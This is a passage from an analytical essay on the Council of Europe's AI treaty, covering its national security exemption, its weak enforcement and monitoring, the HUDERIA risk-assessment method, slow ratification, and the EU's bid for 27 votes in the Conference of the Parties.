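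She mostly loses protection before the harm occurs. The AI treaty would have required someone to assess the system's risks, which might have exposed its errors before anyone followed her. Stop Killer Robots asks in *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* why a military or security purpose should excuse a system from the impact assessments and minimum transparency it would need in civilian use. A court case is a slow substitute, since the first of the *Big Brother Watch* applications dates from 2013, eight years before the final judgment. A person who never learns of the surveillance may not bring a case at all. The outcome is also hard to predict because, as Babická and Giacomin note, the court has allowed governments more latitude in some security cases than in others.

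If the cameras were at a station in the United States, which has also signed the AI treaty, the Strasbourg court would have no jurisdiction. The United States has ratified the UN covenant, which protects privacy, but it has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the covenant's monitoring committee. The commuter would have to rely on American law and courts. Article 3(2) would not raise the standard those courts apply, since it refers only to international law that is already "applicable".

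CINGO warned of this problem in 2023, saying that the standards of the European Convention on Human Rights would not bind non-European Parties unless the AI treaty itself included them. Hoxtell credits campaigners with securing the reference to human rights law in Article 3(2). That reference is better than none, but it does not bind Parties across the Atlantic to the Convention's standards.

This makes the reply hard to reconcile with Berset's case for a treaty "open to the world". Other human rights law fills much of the gap in Europe, which already has a strong court, but less of it in many of the countries that would have to join for the Convention to become global.

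### The EU's instruction to the Commission

Governments could still narrow the gap by agreeing on where national security ends and ordinary policing begins. The obvious place is the Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations on interpreting the Convention. But in its April 2026 decision approving ratification, the Council of the European Union wrote that the Commission should "refrain from discussing or taking any position on" AI activities related to national security at the Conference's meetings.

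The Council gave three reasons: the Convention excludes these activities, the AI Act excludes them too, and national security is the member states' responsibility. The first is slightly inaccurate, because under Article 3(2) a Party need not apply the Convention to security work but may choose to. The second omits a difference in wording. The AI Act exempts systems used *exclusively* for national security, whereas the Convention exempts any activity "related to" it. If police and an intelligence service shared a face recognition system, the Act's exemption would not obviously cover it, but the intelligence service's own use could still be exempt from the Convention.

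The instruction appears in the decision's preamble, not its operative articles. It does not bind other Parties, so Norway or Ukraine could raise the subject once they had ratified. The Commission can also still discuss ordinary police use of AI. But if a government reclassified its police cameras as a security measure, the Conference would first have to ask whether national security was really involved, and the EU's representative has instructions to stay out of that discussion.

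## Enforcement, and who has joined

The Convention leaves most enforcement to each country's own institutions. The Conference of the Parties cannot order a government to do anything, and the EU's representative there is to stay silent on national security. If a Party's welfare agency used AI to look for fraud, stopped a woman's benefits because of the result and refused to tell her why, the Conference could not order the government to give her an explanation.

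### From a complaint to a dispute between states

She would first turn to Article 14, which covers information and complaints. The article is heavily qualified in the treaty text that the Council of the EU (2024) circulated. A Party must provide remedies only as far as its other international obligations require them, and must pass on information only "where appropriate and applicable". Still, a Party that gave her nowhere to complain would breach the treaty.

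Under Article 26 each Party must also have at least one oversight body that works independently and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lets governments use existing regulators, or put oversight functions inside a government body if those functions are separate enough from the people they supervise. The treaty text describes the obligations to be overseen "as given effect by the Parties", which suggests that the overseer checks the agency against national law. If that law is inadequate because parliament never gave claimants a right to an explanation, the overseer may be unable to help.

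The reports required by Article 24 should show a gap of that kind. Each Party must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and companies. The Conference will decide the format and process for these reports. It may hold public hearings, but no article provides for anyone to verify a government's report.

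If a report does reveal a problem, the Conference can recommend how Parties should interpret the Convention. These recommendations are not binding, but the Council of Europe expects Parties to take them into account in good faith. The Conference has no fixed timetable. The Secretary General convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. One passage in the Explanatory Report implies that it can meet only on such a request, but the treaty's wording is broader. So Berset or his successor will at least have the useful power to call a meeting that governments would rather put off.

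Another Party could also take up the woman's case under Article 29. The two governments would then have to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. They could turn to the Conference only if both agreed, and its role would be consultative. Such disputes will probably be rare, since governments seldom bring formal complaints about how other governments treat their own citizens.

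The closest thing to a sanction is Article 23(8), which lets the Conference restrict the participation of a Party that has lost its Council of Europe membership for seriously violating the organisation's Statute. Breaking the AI treaty would not by itself be enough to trigger this restriction. A Party that disliked the criticism could also leave the treaty with three to four months' notice.

### No fines, expert monitors or right of complaint

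Individuals cannot bring a case under the Convention before an international court or committee. No independent experts will examine their government's record, and nobody can fine that government.

Woll (2025) compares the Convention with the AI Act in *Das Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über KI und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit*, a German-language article in the journal ZEuS, and describes the Convention's enforcement as informal steering, voluntary commitment and political accountability. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company that uses a prohibited AI practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, and the EU's Court of Justice can give binding rulings on what the Act means.

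The comparison of fines is a little unfair to the Convention. The Act's largest fines are for companies that break its rules, whereas the Convention binds governments, and human rights treaties do not normally include fines for governments. Woll also points out that the EU has legislative and judicial powers that the Council of Europe lacks. But she adds that the Council of Europe is capable of stronger enforcement than this, because the European Convention on Human Rights has a court.

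The lack of expert monitors is harder to excuse. The Council of Europe's treaty on national minorities is also a framework convention, and it has an advisory committee of independent experts who study each Party's reports and visit the country. The negotiators could therefore have included independent monitoring in the AI treaty while keeping its principles general.

Campaigners also criticise the treaty's drafting. ECNL said its imprecise language raises doubts about legal certainty and enforceability, and mocked the phrase "seek to ensure". The text supports this criticism in places. A Party need only "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know they are dealing with an AI system. It must assess the need for a ban only on uses that it itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A critic would find it hard to prove a breach of either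 duty unless the government had done nothing.

Hoxtell is less critical, mainly because the Parties have yet to write the rules for the follow-up. He thinks the first states to ratify will have a decisive influence on how much governments disclose. In his view, extensive disclosure could be one of the treaty's most tangible contributions, but it could also deter governments that have not ratified. In designing the reports, the Parties therefore face the same choice the negotiators did, between a demanding treaty and a widely accepted one.

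### Peer pressure, courts and HUDERIA

In June 2024, Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked negotiators what a binding treaty adds if states can carry it out however they like, perhaps even through self-regulation by companies. David Fairchild, who had led Canada's delegation, replied that a "half loaf is better than no loaf" and that additional protocols could improve the treaty later, according to EuroDIG's automatic transcript. Hernández Ramos, then head of Spain's delegation, agreed that a general commitment was better than nothing.

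The treaty could be strengthened by amendment or by protocol. An amendment needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers and then the acceptance of every Party, so any one Party can block it. The Council of Europe says the drafters intended amendments mainly for minor, technical changes and expected major ones to come through protocols. A protocol could add a monitoring body for the states that wanted one, but the governments most in need of monitoring could stay out.

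Peer pressure may raise standards, as the Parliamentary Assembly had hoped. The Cybercrime Convention also relies on a committee of its own Parties, which has assessed how they carry out particular articles. But the AI treaty's Parties must adopt their rules of procedure by consensus within a year of its entry into force. A government that objects to tough questions can therefore hold out against them at the start, when the Conference decides how to handle reports.

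Courts are a better answer to Benedek because they can act without the Conference. Hernández Ramos argued that judges could apply the general principles case by case. He said it is easier to recognise a deepfake in a particular case than to write a general law on disinformation. Woll notes that governments must first turn the Convention into national law, so what a judge can do with it will depend partly on the government whose conduct is in question.

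Woll suggests that the European Court of Human Rights could also use the treaty to interpret rights that people already have. She cites *Glukhin v. Russia*, a 2023 judgment from before the AI treaty existed, in which the court treated biometric surveillance in public places as highly intrusive and found violations of privacy and free expression. In a similar case about the welfare agency, the court could look to the treaty for what a claimant should be able to find out about an algorithm. This would help only people within the court's jurisdiction who could show that the agency had interfered with a right under the older convention.

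HUDERIA, the voluntary assessment method, is meant to prevent such cases. The Council of Europe developed it with Britain's Alan Turing Institute, and the Committee on AI published it in November 2024. An agency that uses it works out how a system could affect people's rights, democracy and the rule of law, then records the risks and plans how to reduce them. With it, our welfare agency might have noticed that it could not explain its decisions. Any country can use the method, whether or not it has signed the treaty.

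According to Woll, the committee that prepared the negotiations had wanted this kind of assessment for all types of AI, throughout a system's life, but the final treaty contains only a looser duty to manage risks.

Take-up so far is modest. Hoxtell reports that members and observer states have piloted the method and that the Council of Europe has helped smaller member states apply it. The HUDERIA Academy, a training course in June 2025, involved 30 countries and 100 participants, including some from small and medium-sized companies. Canada contributed a case study from its immigration department, which Fairchild said uses a substantial number of AI systems. These figures are evidence of interest among officials, but they don't count the agencies that have assessed a system or changed one as a result. Hoxtell also found that funding for further training was uncertain. The Council of Europe's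 budget has been tighter since it expelled Russia.

### One ratification

None of these procedures has started. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database gave no date of entry into force for any signatory, although several websites describe the Convention as already in force. The database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, and only the EU had ratified. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, with Berset present.

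The Convention enters into force once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is a signatory but not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. The treaty text refers to "signatories", although Wahl (2025), in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, gives the rule as five *states*, which would leave out the EU.

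The EU has also made those three harder to find, because the Council of the European Union decided that only the EU, not its 27 countries, should become a Party. That leaves the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, of which 15 have signed. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification. If the four missing ratifications all came in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first national reports would be due by April 2029. Hoxtell thought the treaty would probably reach five ratifications, but doubted that enough countries would join for the follow-up to have much effect.

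### Whether flexibility has brought countries in

Five of the 20 states that have signed are outside Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. All five helped negotiate the text, as did six other non-member states that have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

Uruguay signed in September 2025. The four states that have signed since then are Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia and Albania, all members of the Council of Europe. The last three are also EU candidates and would have to adopt the AI Act when they join, so a stricter treaty would probably not have deterred them from signing.

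The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which pressed for the looser text, have all signed the treaty, but none has ratified it. Hoxtell considers American ratification "highly unlikely" under the Trump administration. That judgement rests on an interview with a government participant in the talks, but it is plausible. The treaty's rules for government contractors were designed to fit the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which President Trump has rescinded, and a treaty normally needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

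So far, this is poor evidence that flexibility increases participation, if participation means accepting the obligations. Flexibility has attracted some signatures, perhaps including the American one. The only signatory to have ratified is the EU, which had wanted stricter rules on companies and already had the AI Act. But Norway, which has promised to apply the treaty's full obligations to companies, has not ratified, so the delays can't all be due to governments that wanted a weak text.

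China and India took no part in the negotiations and cannot sign the Convention yet, so their absence is weaker evidence against it than it looks. For now, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that helped draft it can sign. Once it is in force, the Committee of Ministers may invite other states, but only if the Parties consent unanimously, so Berset's phrase "open to the world" needs some qualification. The American argument for covering national security was partly that it would keep out states like China that disregard human rights. The unanimity rule weakens that argument, because any Party could veto their invitation.

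The Council of Europe has been courting other countries, and Hoxtell names Brazil, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana, Cameroon and South Korea as having expressed interest in becoming observers. They too cannot join until four more signatories ratify.

Berset's comparison with the Cybercrime Convention is more encouraging, up to a point. That treaty opened for signature in November 2001 and, like the AI treaty, needed five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from member states. At the age the AI treaty had reached in October 2026, it had four, from Albania, Croatia, Estonia and Hungary, and it entered into force in July 2004. It had four signatories from outside Europe, one fewer than the AI treaty has. Today it has at least 76 Parties, so at least 30 must be from outside the Council of Europe. The United States took almost five years to ratify, Japan more than ten and Canada more than thirteen.

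A slow start therefore proves little. But only by joining the Cybercrime Convention do governments get its legal route for obtaining electronic evidence from one another's territory, whereas they can copy the AI treaty's principles into their own law, and use HUDERIA, without ratifying the treaty. I expect that difference to matter more than the treaty's loose wording.

### The EU's 27 votes

A new Party gets a say in the Conference. Hoxtell suggests that if some important states ratify, others may follow because they want a say too. How much influence each Party has depends on how the Parties share out the votes, which the treaty leaves to the rules of procedure.

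In its April 2026 decision, the Council of the European Union wrote that the EU would seek 27 votes, one for each member state, although it is a single Party. It would then have 27 of 31 votes if four states joined it to bring the treaty into force, and 27 of 47 if all 20 signatory states ratified. In either case, wherever the rules allowed decisions by simple majority, the EU could pass a recommendation on how to interpret the Convention against the wishes of every other Party.

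Critics of the treaty might welcome a Conference that the EU could control, since the EU could use its votes to press for demanding reports and for interpretations close to the AI Act. Other governments have less reason to welcome it. Fairchild said in 2024 that "a European body of law is not interesting to Canada" when it signs an international treaty, and a seat at the Conference would be worth less to Canada or Japan if the EU could control the outcome.

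The other Parties can refuse to give the EU 27 votes, because the rules need consensus. If they do, the Commission should propose letting the member states join the Convention alongside the EU. As members of the Council of Europe, these states would not need anyone else's consent to join, and each could then claim its own vote.
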